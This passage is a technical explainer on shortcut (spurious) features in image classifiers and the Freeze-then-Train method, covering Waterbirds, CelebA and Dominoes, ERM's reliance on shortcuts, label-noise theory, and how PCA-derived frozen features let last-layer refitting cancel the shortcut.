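# Freeze-then-train and other methods that learn features without labels before supervised training

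## Shortcut features and the idea of learning features before using labels

*Freeze then Train* (Ye, Zou and Zhang, 2023) proposes training a classifier by choosing some of a neural network's features without using the labels and learning the rest from the labels. Several other methods divide training into similar stages. They address the same problem, which is that a classifier trained on labelled examples often relies on something that merely accompanies the right answer. The standard example is Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which the type of bird matches the background in 95% of the training images. A classifier can therefore score 95% on them by detecting water and ignoring the bird.

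Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs from an existing collection and pasted each one onto a water background (ocean or lake) or a land background (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Gulls, pelicans, mallards and other seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and every other species counts as a landbird. In the training set, 95% of each type are on the matching background, which leaves only 56 waterbirds on land and 184 landbirds on water among 4,795 images. In the test set, half of each type are on each background, so the background doesn't predict the type of bird. Researchers still use the dataset, for instance in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026).

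A **core feature** is a property of the input whose relation to the label stays the same in training and in deployment. In this example, it is the bird's appearance. A **shortcut feature**, which many papers call a spurious feature, predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Ye and colleagues treat a feature as a function $\phi$ of the image $x$, and call it core if the distribution of the label $y$ given $\phi(x)$ is the same in both environments, and spurious if it is not. The background is spurious by this definition. In the training set, about 85% of the pictures with water behind the bird show a waterbird, compared with less than 2% of those with land. In the test set, the figure is 22% for either background, so knowing the background does not help predict the label.

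(The literature also speaks of "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. As *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts, the horse was relying on the facial expressions of whoever asked the question.)

### Why ordinary training accepts the shortcut

The ordinary way to train a classifier is **empirical risk minimisation**, or ERM. It picks the network parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average loss over the $n$ training examples:

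$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the network's output for image $x_i$, and the loss $\ell$ grows as the output departs from the label $y_i$. The images on which bird and background disagree are the informative ones, but every image has the same weight, so these 240 images supply only 5% of the terms in the sum.

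To see the damage one has to split up the test data. Sagawa and colleagues form four groups, one for each combination of bird and background, and report **worst-group accuracy**, the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst:

$$\min_{g}\ \Pr_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\hat{y}_\theta(x) = y\big]$$

where $P_g$ is the distribution of images in group $g$ and $\hat{y}_\theta(x)$ is the predicted label. With ordinary settings, their ERM network reached 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. The average hides the failure because they weighted the groups by their shares of the training set, where exceptions are rare. The network had also fitted every training image perfectly, the 56 waterbirds on land included. It had fitted those exceptions without acquiring a rule that carried over to new ones.

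Ye and colleagues group images by the shortcut alone because they deliberately add wrong labels to their data, and groups based on wrong labels would mean little. This gives them two groups instead of four, so their worst-group figures are not directly comparable with those of Sagawa and colleagues.

Using the background is not a mistake by ERM's standard. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that a regression model faces a trade-off between test loss and reliance on the spurious feature, which implies that this reliance can improve performance on data resembling the training data. It becomes a problem when conditions change. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, a 2024 survey by Ye, Zheng and colleagues, gives the example of networks for recognising pneumonia in chest X-rays that relied on metal tokens, which differed from hospital to hospital, instead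 of signs of the disease.

The network can be divided into two parts. The **encoder** turns an image into a list of $m$ numbers, called its features. The **last layer** computes a weighted sum of those numbers for each class, and the class with the highest sum is the prediction. In this field, "feature" can mean either a property, such as "has a hooked beak", or a number in the list. The two rarely match one to one, since a single property usually affects many of the numbers. **Freezing** a part of the network means keeping its parameters fixed while training changes the rest.

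A shortcut may cause the encoder to represent the bird poorly, or the encoder may represent the bird well while the last layer puts most of its weight on the background. The second problem can be corrected easily by refitting the last layer on a small set of suitable labelled images. A poor representation of the bird is much harder to repair once the encoder has been trained, and freeze-then-train is meant to prevent it.

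### CelebA and Dominoes

Most of the experiments also use two datasets besides Waterbirds. One is CelebA, which has 162,770 images of celebrity faces in its training set. The task is to tell blond hair from other hair, and the shortcut is gender. According to *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021), 24.2% of the women in the training images are blond and 2.0% of the men. A man's face is therefore strong evidence against blond hair, but a woman's face is weak evidence either way. The ERM network of Sagawa and colleagues had an average accuracy of 94.8% on CelebA and 41.1% on the worst group.

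Ye and colleagues strengthened the shortcut in CelebA by discarding most of the images of women without blond hair, reducing their number from 71,629 to 4,053. Gender then matches hair colour in about 94% of each class. The match is almost as close in their test images, so a model that relies on gender can still do well on average. Worst-group accuracy is therefore more informative than average accuracy on their version of the dataset.

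Dominoes is a synthetic dataset in which each image joins a small colour photograph of a car or truck, from the CIFAR-10 dataset, to a handwritten zero or one from MNIST. Ye and colleagues put the photograph on top, as the core feature, and the digit underneath, as the shortcut. The design goes back to *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020), which always paired zeros with cars and ones with trucks, so that either half was enough for a perfect score. The networks in that study used only the digit. They separated the classes no better than chance when the team shuffled the digits among the images, but shuffling the photographs did not change their performance. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues call this tendency to use the simplest available feature simplicity bias.

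Unlike the other two datasets, Dominoes lets researchers control how reliably each half of an image predicts the training label. Ye and colleagues do this by flipping a chosen share of the photograph labels and, separately, of the digit labels before joining the halves. The table gives the group sizes before any flipping.

| Dataset | Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
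| | landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| | waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
| | waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |
| CelebA, after the cut | not blond, woman | 4,053 | 546 |
| | not blond, man | 66,874 | 7,535 |
| | blond, woman | 22,880 | 2,480 |
| | blond, man | 1,387 | 180 |
| Dominoes | car with zero | 5,000 | 500 |
| | car with one | 0 | 500 |
| | truck with zero | 0 | 500 |
| | truck with one | 5,000 | 500 |

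Some papers, including *Simple data balancing*, report the Waterbirds counts with the two bird names swapped. Sagawa and colleagues, who made the dataset, identify the group of 56 as waterbirds on land.

### Two ways of choosing features without labels

A method that learns features without labels needs another criterion for choosing which features to keep. A feature that meets such a criterion is called a **salient feature**, and two criteria are common.

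**Principal component analysis** (PCA) goes by variance. Let $z_i$ be the list of $m$ features that the encoder gives for image $i$, and $\bar{z}$ the average of these lists. PCA computes the covariance matrix

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(z_i-\bar{z})(z_i-\bar{z})^\top$$

and finds the direction $w$, a vector of length one, for which the variance $w^\top C w$ is largest. That direction is the eigenvector of $C$ with the largest eigenvalue, and the eigenvalue equals the variance along it. The next component is the direction of largest variance at right angles to the first, and so on down the list. Take two features that each have variance 5 and have covariance 4. The first component is their sum (scaled to length one), with variance 9, and the second is their difference, with variance 1. Keeping only the first component halves the number of features and retains 90% of the variance. The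 label $y$ appears nowhere in the calculation, which protects PCA from a misleading label but also means that a large variance is no guarantee of usefulness. Scenery can vary more from picture to picture than birds do.

**Self-supervised learning** trains the encoder itself, on a task made out of the unlabelled data. In the contrastive version, the researcher makes two altered copies of every image, say by cropping and changing the colours, and trains the encoder to give the two copies similar features and different images dissimilar ones. If $z_i$ and $z_i'$ are the features of the two copies of image $i$, a common loss is

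$$-\log \frac{\exp(s(z_i, z_i')/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(s(z_i, z_j')/\tau)}$$

where $s$ measures similarity, $\tau$ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss separates near matches from far ones, and the sum runs over all the images in the batch. The loss is small when each copy resembles its partner more than it resembles anything else. Other versions hide part of an image and train the network to fill in the gap. In the contrastive version, the encoder tends to keep whatever survives the alterations and tells one image from another. That may be the bird, and it may equally be the lake, if the lake is visible in both crops.

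### The sequence of stages

Training on labels strengthens whatever predicts the labels. If the background predicts them more reliably than the bird does, the features that describe the bird can lose out, even though they are the ones that will matter later. Ye and colleagues trace the trouble to treating the label as an absolute authority, and they doubt that a cleverer supervised method would help so long as it too depends on the label. Without information about the new conditions, nobody can say which of two predictive features will stop working. Their remedy is to choose some features by a criterion that has nothing to do with the label, and to put these out of reach of the training that follows:

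1. Start from an encoder that somebody has already trained on a large general collection, and choose a share of its features without labels. Ye and colleagues use PCA for this in their experiments.
2. Freeze those features.
3. Train a second copy of the encoder on the labels by ERM, together with a last layer that takes in both the frozen and the trainable features.
4. In the new conditions, refit the last layer on a small labelled set in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label.

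In the first stage, "without labels" means without the labels of the task at hand. The starting encoder in these experiments was pretrained on ImageNet, a large set of photographs with its own labels, and already responds to many kinds of object. Ye and colleagues note that PCA on the output of a randomly initialised network will not work.

The method keeps core features available but does not by itself remove shortcuts. The frozen set may contain background features as well as bird features, and the features trained on labels will very likely include more background features. Until the end of the third stage, training pushes the last layer to use these background features just as plain ERM does. Only the fourth-stage data contain information about which features are reliable. Ye and colleagues concede that the method may do no better than ERM if the core features are too complex for the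 label-free step to capture.

The fourth stage is older than the rest. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network on Waterbirds by ERM and then tested it on birds against plain grey. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% with the usual backgrounds to 93.7% with grey ones, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds. When they removed the exceptions from the training set, so that background and bird always agreed, accuracy was 38.4% with the usual backgrounds and 94% with grey. The encoder evidently represented the birds well, and the fault lay mostly in how the last layer weighted its features. Refitting that layer was often enough to fix the classifier. Some of the bird features may have come from ImageNet, on which these networks were also pretrained, though the team reports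 similar results on other datasets without pretraining.

On Dominoes, with the digit now on top, they could recover the core feature from the encoder in most versions of the task, even from some networks that scored 0% on the worst group. But they could not do so with high accuracy for cars and trucks when the digit matched the label in every training image, which is the setting Shah and colleagues had used.

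Ye, Zou and Zhang asked more generally when refitting falls short, and their answer depends on whether the core feature or the shortcut is the noisier predictor of the label. Waterbirds is a favourable case because the bird determines the label without error, while the background is wrong 5% of the time. When the shortcut predicts the label more reliably than the core feature does, ERM can leave the encoder with features that work less well under the new conditions than the ones it started with.

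## How training on labels can weaken the core features

Ye and colleagues explain the damage with a model simple enough to analyse on paper. It replaces the class label with a number $y$ and the image with two lists of numbers, $x_1$ for the core feature and $x_2$ for the shortcut. The label follows the core feature with some error, both in training and later:

$$y = x_1\beta + \varepsilon_c$$

The shortcut follows the label in the training data and is pure noise in the new conditions:

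$$x_2 = \begin{cases} y\gamma^\top + \varepsilon_s & \text{in training} \\ \varepsilon_s & \text{in the new conditions} \end{cases}$$

Here $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are fixed vectors of length one, and the two errors are independent with mean zero. The variance of $\varepsilon_c$, $\eta_c^2$, is the **core noise** and measures how far the label departs from what the core feature would predict. The variance of $\varepsilon_s$ in each direction, $\eta_s^2$, is the **shortcut noise**. The paper's term for both is non-realizable noise.

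The network is linear and has two layers, so its output is $f(x) = xWb$. The matrix $W$ is the encoder, with $m$ features, and $b$ is the last layer. Ye and colleagues train both to minimise the squared error, then keep $W$ and refit $b$ in the new conditions. They assume unlimited training data and gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

### The weight on the core feature

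Since the network is linear, only the product $v = Wb$ matters for its predictions. Let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be the parts of $v$ that act on the core feature and the shortcut, and let $s = \gamma^\top v_2$ be the fraction of the label that the network reads off the shortcut. In training, the prediction error is then

$$xv - y = x_1\big(v_1 - (1-s)\beta\big) - (1-s)\,\varepsilon_c + \varepsilon_s v_2$$

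These three terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up. Setting $v_1 = (1-s)\beta$ removes the first term, and $v_2 = s\gamma$ keeps the third as small as it can be for a given $s$. That leaves a mean squared error of $(1-s)^2\eta_c^2 + s^2\eta_s^2$, which is smallest when the weight on the core feature, $1-s$, equals

$$\alpha = \frac{\eta_s^2}{\eta_c^2 + \eta_s^2}$$

This result, the paper's Lemma 1, is also the standard rule for averaging two measurements of unequal precision, which weights each measurement in inverse proportion to its noise variance. With a noise variance of 4 for the core feature and 1 for the shortcut, $\alpha$ is 0.2. The mean squared error in training is then 0.8, compared with 1 for the shortcut alone and 4 for the core feature alone. ERM can therefore lower its training error by keeping some of the core feature, even when the shortcut is the better predictor.

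### What refitting does to the noise

In the new conditions, the shortcut part of the input is only noise. Take the simplest case, in which the encoder has a single feature ($m = 1$). After training, that feature is proportional to $\alpha x_1\beta + (1-\alpha)\varepsilon_s\gamma$, and the last layer can do nothing except multiply it by some number $c$. If $g$ is the variance of the core signal $x_1\beta$, the mean squared error is

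$$(1 - c\alpha)^2 g + c^2(1-\alpha)^2\eta_s^2 + \eta_c^2$$

A larger $c$ restores more of the core signal missing from the prediction (the first term), but it also adds more of the shortcut's noise (the second term), so the best $c$ is a compromise. The third term is the core noise, which no predictor can remove. The table shows the tradeoff for a core signal variance of 10.

| Core noise | Shortcut noise | $\alpha$ | Weight on core after refitting | Weight on shortcut after refitting | Refitted error | Lowest possible error | Ratio |
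|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.24 | 1.24 | 1 | 1.24 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 4.50 | 2.5 | 1.80 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.38 | 1.54 | 10.15 | 4 | 2.54 |

In the last row, fully restoring the core signal would take $c = 5$, but the shortcut's noise would then add 16 to the error. Refitting therefore gives $c \approx 1.9$, which recovers only 38% of the signal. The resulting error of 10.15 is not far below the 14 from always predicting the average label.

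Two theorems extend this to encoders with many features. Write $\ell_{te}$ for the loss after refitting and $\ell^* = \eta_c^2/2$ for the lowest possible loss. Theorem 1 covers the favourable case, $0 < \eta_c < \eta_s$. Provided that $v$ stays at least some fixed distance from zero throughout training, then at any training time $t$

$$\ell_{te}(W(t)) \le \left(1 + \frac{\eta_c^2}{\eta_s^2}\right)\ell^* + O(1/t)$$

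The factor in brackets is the ratio obtained by fully restoring the core signal. For the first row of the table it is 1.25, just above the exact value of 1.24.

Theorem 2 covers the unfavourable case, $\eta_c > \eta_s > 0$, and gives a lower bound on the damage once training has converged:

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{\ell_{te}(W(t))}{\ell^*} \ge 1 + \frac{\eta_c^2}{2\eta_s^2}\,\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{1}{2\eta_s^2\,\|\Sigma^{-1}\|\,\|W_1^\dagger\|^2}\right)$$

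Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the core inputs, $W_1$ is the part of the trained encoder that acts on them, and $W_1^\dagger$ is its pseudo-inverse. (The appendix omits the inverse of $\Sigma$ from the statement of a supporting lemma and from the last line of the theorem's proof, but the lemma's proof includes it.) The theorem requires $W_1$ to have full column rank, which means that no combination of the features responds to the shortcut alone. If such a combination existed, the last layer could subtract it to recover the core signal cleanly. When some combination responds almost only to the shortcut, the norm of $W_1^\dagger$ is large and the theorem guarantees only a small amount of damage. Freeze-then-train succeeds in this model because its frozen features supply a second mixture of core and shortcut, in different proportions, which makes the subtraction possible.

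The lower bound is loose. For the last row of the table, with a last-layer weight of 1 at the end of training, it guarantees a ratio of at least 1.4, while the true ratio is 2.54. The ratio rises steadily and is already 1.8 in the middle row. It doesn't jump where the two noises are equal, although the theorems divide the cases there.

### Encoders before and after ERM

To test the idea on real networks, Ye and colleagues refitted a last layer on each ImageNet-pretrained encoder before and after training the encoder by ERM, and took the difference in accuracy. They created noise by flipping labels in both the training data and the refitting data, but measured accuracy on correct labels.

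On Dominoes, they tested all 25 combinations of photograph noise and digit noise at 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20%, running each one five times. The effect of ERM ranged from a gain of 6.7 points to a loss of 12. At any given level of photograph noise, ERM was more useful when the digits were noisier. Since the share of photographs with wrong labels is the same within each of these comparisons, this helps to rule out the simpler explanation that wrong labels harm an encoder regardless of any shortcut.

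They held the shortcut noise at about 5% for Waterbirds and about 6% for CelebA, and raised the core noise from 0 to 10% in both. The table gives worst-group accuracy after refitting, averaged over ten runs. The "before" columns use all the principal components of the starting features, which contain the same information as the features.

| Core noise | Waterbirds, before ERM | Waterbirds, after ERM | CelebA, before ERM | CelebA, after ERM |
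|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.2 | 95.0 | 92.5 | 95.0 |
| 2% | 92.9 | 93.6 | 92.5 | 95.2 |
| 4% | 92.6 | 92.8 | 92.0 | 94.5 |
| 6% | 93.0 | 90.8 | 92.2 | 94.3 |
| 8% | 92.7 | 88.5 | 92.3 | 93.7 |
| 10% | 93.1 | 87.6 | 91.9 | 92.4 |

On Waterbirds, the effect of ERM falls from +1.8 points to −5.5. The starting features do about equally well at every noise level, so wrong labels in the refitting data cannot alone explain the decline. ERM begins to do harm at 6% core noise, just above the shortcut noise of 5%. On CelebA, the gain shrinks from 2.5 points to 0.5 but stays positive, even where the core noise is well above the shortcut noise. This is consistent with the theorems, which compare the trained encoder with the best possible one and imply nothing about how good the ImageNet features were to begin with.

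On Dominoes the team could flip the two sets of labels independently, as the model assumes. On Waterbirds they could not recombine birds and backgrounds in this way, so they kept the shortcut noise constant by taking half of the flipped labels from images where bird and background match and half from the exceptions. At the highest noise level, 10%, about 480 training labels are flipped. Half of these come from the exceptions, and there are only 240 exceptions in total, so by this recipe none keeps its correct label. Every landbird on water is labelled "waterbird", and every waterbird on land is labelled "landbird". At 6% noise, about 96 exceptions are still labelled correctly.

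By the same arithmetic, CelebA still has about 680 useful counterexamples at 10%, which may be one reason ERM never becomes harmful there. The Waterbirds figures are good evidence that ERM can damage an encoder, but weaker evidence that the ratio of the two noises is what matters, because the number of useful counterexamples falls at the same time. Dominoes is a better test of whether the ratio matters.

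### Where the noise has to come from

In the model, the shortcut copies the label, including its noise. If it instead copied the true signal, $x_2 = (x_1\beta)\gamma^\top + \varepsilon_s$, and annotators then added random errors to $y$, the shortcut would contain no information about those errors. So with unlimited data, the best predictor would be $x_1\beta$ alone, and ERM would put no weight on the shortcut however noisy the labels were.

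So the argument applies when the shortcut helps predict the part of the label that the core feature misses. For example, a disease may leave only faint signs on an X-ray, while a tube that doctors inserted after the diagnosis is easy to see. The tube tracks the diagnosis even where the signs of disease are ambiguous. The background of a photo would have a similar effect if annotators used it to guess an animal's species. Ye and colleagues point out that labels have intrinsic variance and that experts make mistakes, but they don't measure how often a shortcut is less noisy than the core feature in unaltered data.

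Random errors can still do harm when data are limited. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, studied linear classifiers with far more parameters than training examples, which can memorise any label they get wrong. Gradient descent tends towards the solution with the smallest weights, and every memorised example makes the weights larger. Suppose that the shortcut matches the true label in a fraction $\gamma$ of the $n$ examples (a different $\gamma$ from the vector above), and that annotators flip a fraction $\eta$ of the labels at random. A classifier based on the core feature has to memorise $\eta n$ examples. One based on the shortcut has to memorise more, and the difference is

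$$n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)$$

Their theorem compares the extra weight that the more complex core feature requires with this number multiplied by a constant weight per memorised example. If the extra weight is at least as large as this product, the shortcut classifier has the smaller weights, and training tends to produce it. With the proportions of Waterbirds, the core feature requires 240 fewer memorised examples than the shortcut if all labels are right, 192 fewer with 10% label noise and 120 fewer with 25%. Noise therefore reduces the advantage of the core feature, although the shortcut never predicts the noisy label better than the core feature does in this set-up.

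The two theories imply different remedies. In Qiao and Low's analysis, more data helps because the number saved grows with $n$. In Ye and colleagues' analysis, the problem persists even with infinite data.

Qiao and Low also added 10% random label noise to a version of Waterbirds, and the worst-group accuracy of ERM fell from 81.5% to 64.6%. They didn't refit the last layer, so we can't tell how much of this loss came from the encoder. Even so, they conjecture that ERM's failures from shortcuts may be less pronounced in practice. Pretraining and data augmentation shorten training, which leaves less time for memorising, and the shortcut may not be the easier feature to learn. For example, gender may be harder to recognise than hair colour. The conjecture rests mainly on the finding that methods designed to resist shortcuts, some of which withstood label noise well on synthetic data, had no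 clear advantage over ERM on real images. That finding is relevant to choosing a method, but it doesn't show that ERM's failures are mild, and the 17-point drop on Waterbirds is large.

*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) also examines memorising, in a small non-linear network trained on images that combine a true signal with image-specific noise, some of them with randomly flipped labels. It proves that training has two stages. The network first learns the signal and predicts the true class of every training example, including the mislabelled ones. Later it fits many of the wrong labels by memorising the noise in those images, and it becomes less accurate on test data that contain the same noise. If this carries over to large networks, stopping training early would prevent some of the damage. Ye and colleagues trained for 100 epochs (passes through the data)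 on Waterbirds and 200 on Dominoes. Their theory assumes unlimited data, so it does not cover memorising.

### Accounts that do not depend on label noise

The results of Kirichenko and colleagues showed that ERM uses the background on the original Waterbirds. The core noise there is zero, so $\alpha$ is 1 and the linear model implies that ERM will end up ignoring the background. Something besides label noise must therefore make ERM use the shortcut, and several groups have looked for an explanation in the order in which networks learn features.

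Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, analysed a two-layer non-linear network. Each input is the sum of a core vector $v_c$, a shortcut vector $v_s$ and random variation. In the first steps of training, the contribution of each to the output grows in proportion to

$$\text{core: } n_c\,\|v_c\|^2 \qquad\qquad \text{shortcut: } (n_{c,s} - n_{c',s})\,\|v_s\|^2$$

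where $n_c$ is the size of class $c$, and $n_{c,s}$ and $n_{c',s}$ are the numbers of examples with the shortcut in that class and in the other. For waterbirds and water these counts are 1,113 for the class and 1,057 − 184 = 873 for the shortcut. The water therefore takes the lead only if its squared magnitude is at least 1.27 times that of the bird. A shortcut has to be conspicuous as well as common.

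A second theorem concerns a slightly later point in training and resembles the result of Ye and colleagues. A feature's noise-to-signal ratio is its standard deviation divided by its magnitude, $R = \sigma/\|v\|$. If the classes are balanced and exceptions are rare, the core feature contributes at most about $\sqrt{2}\,R_s/R_c$ to the output for a typical example. When the shortcut's ratio $R_s$ is a tenth of the core feature's ratio $R_c$, this bound is about 0.14, compared with labels of 1 and −1. Yang and colleagues argue that the imbalance between the features then lasts, because the shortcut alone brings the loss on most examples close to zero and leaves little to learn from them.

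Noise here means variation in how a feature looks, and the labels are all correct. A version of the noise argument therefore holds in a non-linear network even without label errors. But the theorem is about the network's output, and refitting the last layer can correct that output if the encoder still represents the bird well.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a core feature made of two binary inputs. Only whether the two inputs differ indicates the label, so neither input is informative alone. During training, a simple linear shortcut competes with this feature and eventually suppresses it. When the shortcut's correlation with the label is at its maximum, the shortcut inevitably dominates. The paper notes that last-layer retraining assumes the network has learned both features, an assumption that still lacks a theoretical justification.

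*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) also proves that networks learn a frequent and strong shortcut faster early in training. The proof applies to networks so wide that training hardly changes their internal features, so it explains the network's output better than it explains damage to an encoder.

The optimisation method also matters. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares plain stochastic gradient descent with Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter, on a task with a simple shortcut and a complex core feature that determines the label exactly. After refitting the last layer, the researchers could recover more of the core feature and less of the shortcut from the networks trained with Adam. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports a benefit from large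 steps, also in tasks where the core feature predicts the label perfectly. The theory of Ye and colleagues could not have predicted either result, because it uses plain gradient flow, which describes neither Adam nor large steps. Both results suggest that encoders trained on the same data can learn different amounts of the core feature, depending on how they are trained.

*Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) offers another explanation, in which the background need not predict the label. In its model, the core features determine the label perfectly and the background features are unrelated to it. A non-linear network trained from scratch still learns the background, because a typical neuron comes to respond to one class and stay inactive for the other. Images of the neuron's own class push its weights towards everything in the picture, including the background. Images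 of the other class would push the weights back by the same amount, but the neuron is inactive for those images, so its weights don't change. When the background later shifts, the neuron responds less strongly, which also weakens the core signal it carries. Zhang and colleagues prove that a linear network does not have this problem, because the two pushes cancel, so the problem could not have appeared in the linear model of Ye and colleagues.

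They also trained encoders without labels. They started with encoders that perform well under changed conditions, such as CLIP (an image encoder pretrained on a very large and varied collection), and trained new networks of the same design to reproduce their features. The copies did about as well as the originals on familiar data, but on ImageNet-based tests with changed conditions they closed only about half of the gap in robustness between ordinary networks and the originals. Removing the labels evidently does not guarantee good features.

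Contamination doesn't explain why ERM became more useful on Dominoes as the digits became noisier. The account of Ye and colleagues explains this better, though both mechanisms could well operate together. Zhang and colleagues suspect that pretraining on diverse data reduces contamination, but their evidence is preliminary. If they are right, contamination would have had less effect on the ImageNet-pretrained encoders that Ye and colleagues used than on networks trained from scratch.

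## How freeze-then-train works, step by step

When ERM blends the core feature with the shortcut, refitting the last layer can scale the blend but may be unable to separate the two. Freeze-then-train keeps features that ERM didn't change, which the last layer can use to undo the blend. Ye and colleagues take these features from the pretrained encoder before training on labels changes it.

### The algorithm

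Freeze-then-train takes labelled training images, a pretrained encoder $M$ with $m$ features, and a number $p$ between 0 and 1. The **unsupervised fraction** $p$ is the share of the final features chosen without labels. For Waterbirds and CelebA, Ye and colleagues use a ResNet-50, a standard image network with 2,048 features, and set $p = 0.25$ in their main comparisons, which gives 512 frozen features and 1,536 trainable ones.

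The first stage runs every training image through $M$. For Waterbirds, this produces a table with 4,795 rows, one per image, and 2,048 columns, one per feature. PCA finds the 512 directions along which the rows vary most, and these become the columns of a matrix $W_{ul}$. The frozen features of an image $x$ are $M(x)W_{ul}$. Each one is a weighted sum of all 2,048 original features, so PCA does not just select 512 of them. If the training set is very large, a random sample is enough for this step.

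The second stage freezes both $M$ and $W_{ul}$. The third starts from a second copy of the same pretrained encoder, $M'$, and adds a matrix $W_{sl}$ that reduces its output to 1,536 features. A linear last layer $h$ takes in both sets and gives one score per class:

$$f(x) = h\big(M(x)W_{ul},\; M'(x)W_{sl}\big)$$

ERM then trains $M'$, $W_{sl}$ and $h$ together on the labels. Ye and colleagues use the same optimiser settings and number of passes through the data as for plain ERM. For Dominoes they use a smaller network, ResNet-18, which has 512 features.

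The fourth stage keeps both copies of the encoder fixed, discards $h$, and fits a new linear classifier to all 2,048 features, using labelled data from the new conditions. Ye and colleagues use logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. They draw a set with the same number of images for each value of the shortcut, fit the classifier on one part, and use the other to choose the penalty's strength. Then they repeat the fit on ten random balanced sets and average the weights.

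Setting $p = 0$ turns the method into plain ERM followed by refitting, and $p = 1$ leaves only the principal components. Values in between determine how many features are frozen instead of learned by ERM. Ye and colleagues point out that their network can express anything that a supervised network with $(1-p)m$ features can. But freezing loses some expressive power compared with a supervised network that has all $m$ features, and this argument alone doesn't show whether the benefits outweigh that loss.

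Any label-free method could replace PCA to supply the frozen features, and any supervised method could replace ERM to train the others. Ye and colleagues chose two simple methods so that nobody could attribute the results to a more sophisticated one.

### Size and cost

The finished model contains two encoders, so it is about twice the size of an ordinary one. A ResNet-50 encoder has roughly 23.5 million parameters, so the pair has 47 million, of which training changes only half. Ye and colleagues therefore describe the number of trained parameters as unchanged. Strictly, the matrix $W_{sl}$ adds another 3.1 million. The network can't represent anything new during training as a result, because a linear map followed by a linear last layer is still one linear map. But the matrix restricts the refitted layer, which can use only the 1,536 combinations that $W_{sl}$ outputs.

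PCA is quick enough to run on an ordinary processor. Ye and colleagues report that the third stage takes the same time and graphics memory per pass through the data as ERM. The frozen copy also has to process the images, but this should add little time because it needs no gradients, and computing gradients is the larger part of the work. Having two encoders matters more after training, when every new image has to go through both.

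### The guarantee

The theory uses the linear model in which ERM puts a weight $\alpha$ on the core feature and $1-\alpha$ on the shortcut. PCA now supplies $pm$ frozen features, and gradient flow trains the other $(1-p)m$ together with the last layer. Theorem 3 states that, at any training time $t$,

$$\ell_{te}(W_{FTT}(t)) \le \ell^* + O(1/t)$$

where $\ell_{te}$ is the loss after refitting and $\ell^*$ the lowest possible loss. The excess disappears in the limit, whichever of the two noises is larger. With ERM alone, by contrast, the theory guarantees some lasting damage when the core noise is the larger one.

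Several conditions apply. The core direction $\beta$ must lie within the $k$ directions along which the core inputs vary most, and the variance along each of these must exceed both the core noise and the shortcut noise. The frozen set must have more than $k$ features, so $p > k/m$. With 512 frozen features, $k$ can be at most 511. The trainable part of the network must also keep contributing to the output throughout training, which rules out $p = 1$. Finally, the core noise must not equal one particular value:

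$$\eta_c^2 \ne \eta_s^2\,\beta^\top(\Sigma - \eta_s^2 I)^{-1}\Sigma\beta$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the core inputs and $I$ is the identity matrix. At the excluded value, PCA and ERM produce the same blend of core and shortcut.

The theorem idealises the algorithm by applying PCA to the raw inputs, which have far more dimensions than there are features, rather than to the output of a pretrained encoder. It also assumes unlimited data for both training and refitting. Whether real core features lie among the directions of highest variance is an empirical question.

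### Subtracting one mixture from another

PCA does not have to isolate the core feature for the theorem to hold. It only has to mix core and shortcut in different proportions from ERM. The numerical example with a core signal variance of 10, a core noise variance of 4 and a shortcut noise variance of 1 makes this concrete. Let the core feature and the shortcut each be a single number. The label then has variance 10 + 4 = 14, the shortcut has variance 14 + 1 = 15, and the covariance matrix of the inputs in training is

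$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 10 \\ 10 & 15 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first principal component is proportional to (1, 1.28), with the core's weight listed first and the shortcut's second. It has a variance of 22.8, about 91% of the total. ERM learns the direction (0.2, 0.8), which puts four times as much weight on the shortcut as on the core. PCA's mixture is more even because PCA doesn't use the label, so the shortcut gets no extra weight for predicting it better.

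| Features available to the last layer | Core weight | Shortcut weight | Best refitted error | Ratio to lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM's mixture alone | 0.2 | 0.8 | 10.15 | 2.54 |
| First principal component alone | 1 | 1.28 | 5.41 | 1.35 |
| Both | – | – | 4 | 1 |

With either mixture alone, the last layer has to accept some of the shortcut's noise. With both, it can cancel that noise:

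$$-2.36\begin{pmatrix} 0.2 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix} + 1.47\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1.28 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The result is the core feature at full strength and no shortcut. (The match is exact before rounding.) The remaining error of 4 is the core noise. If PCA's mixture is $(1, c)$, the general weights are

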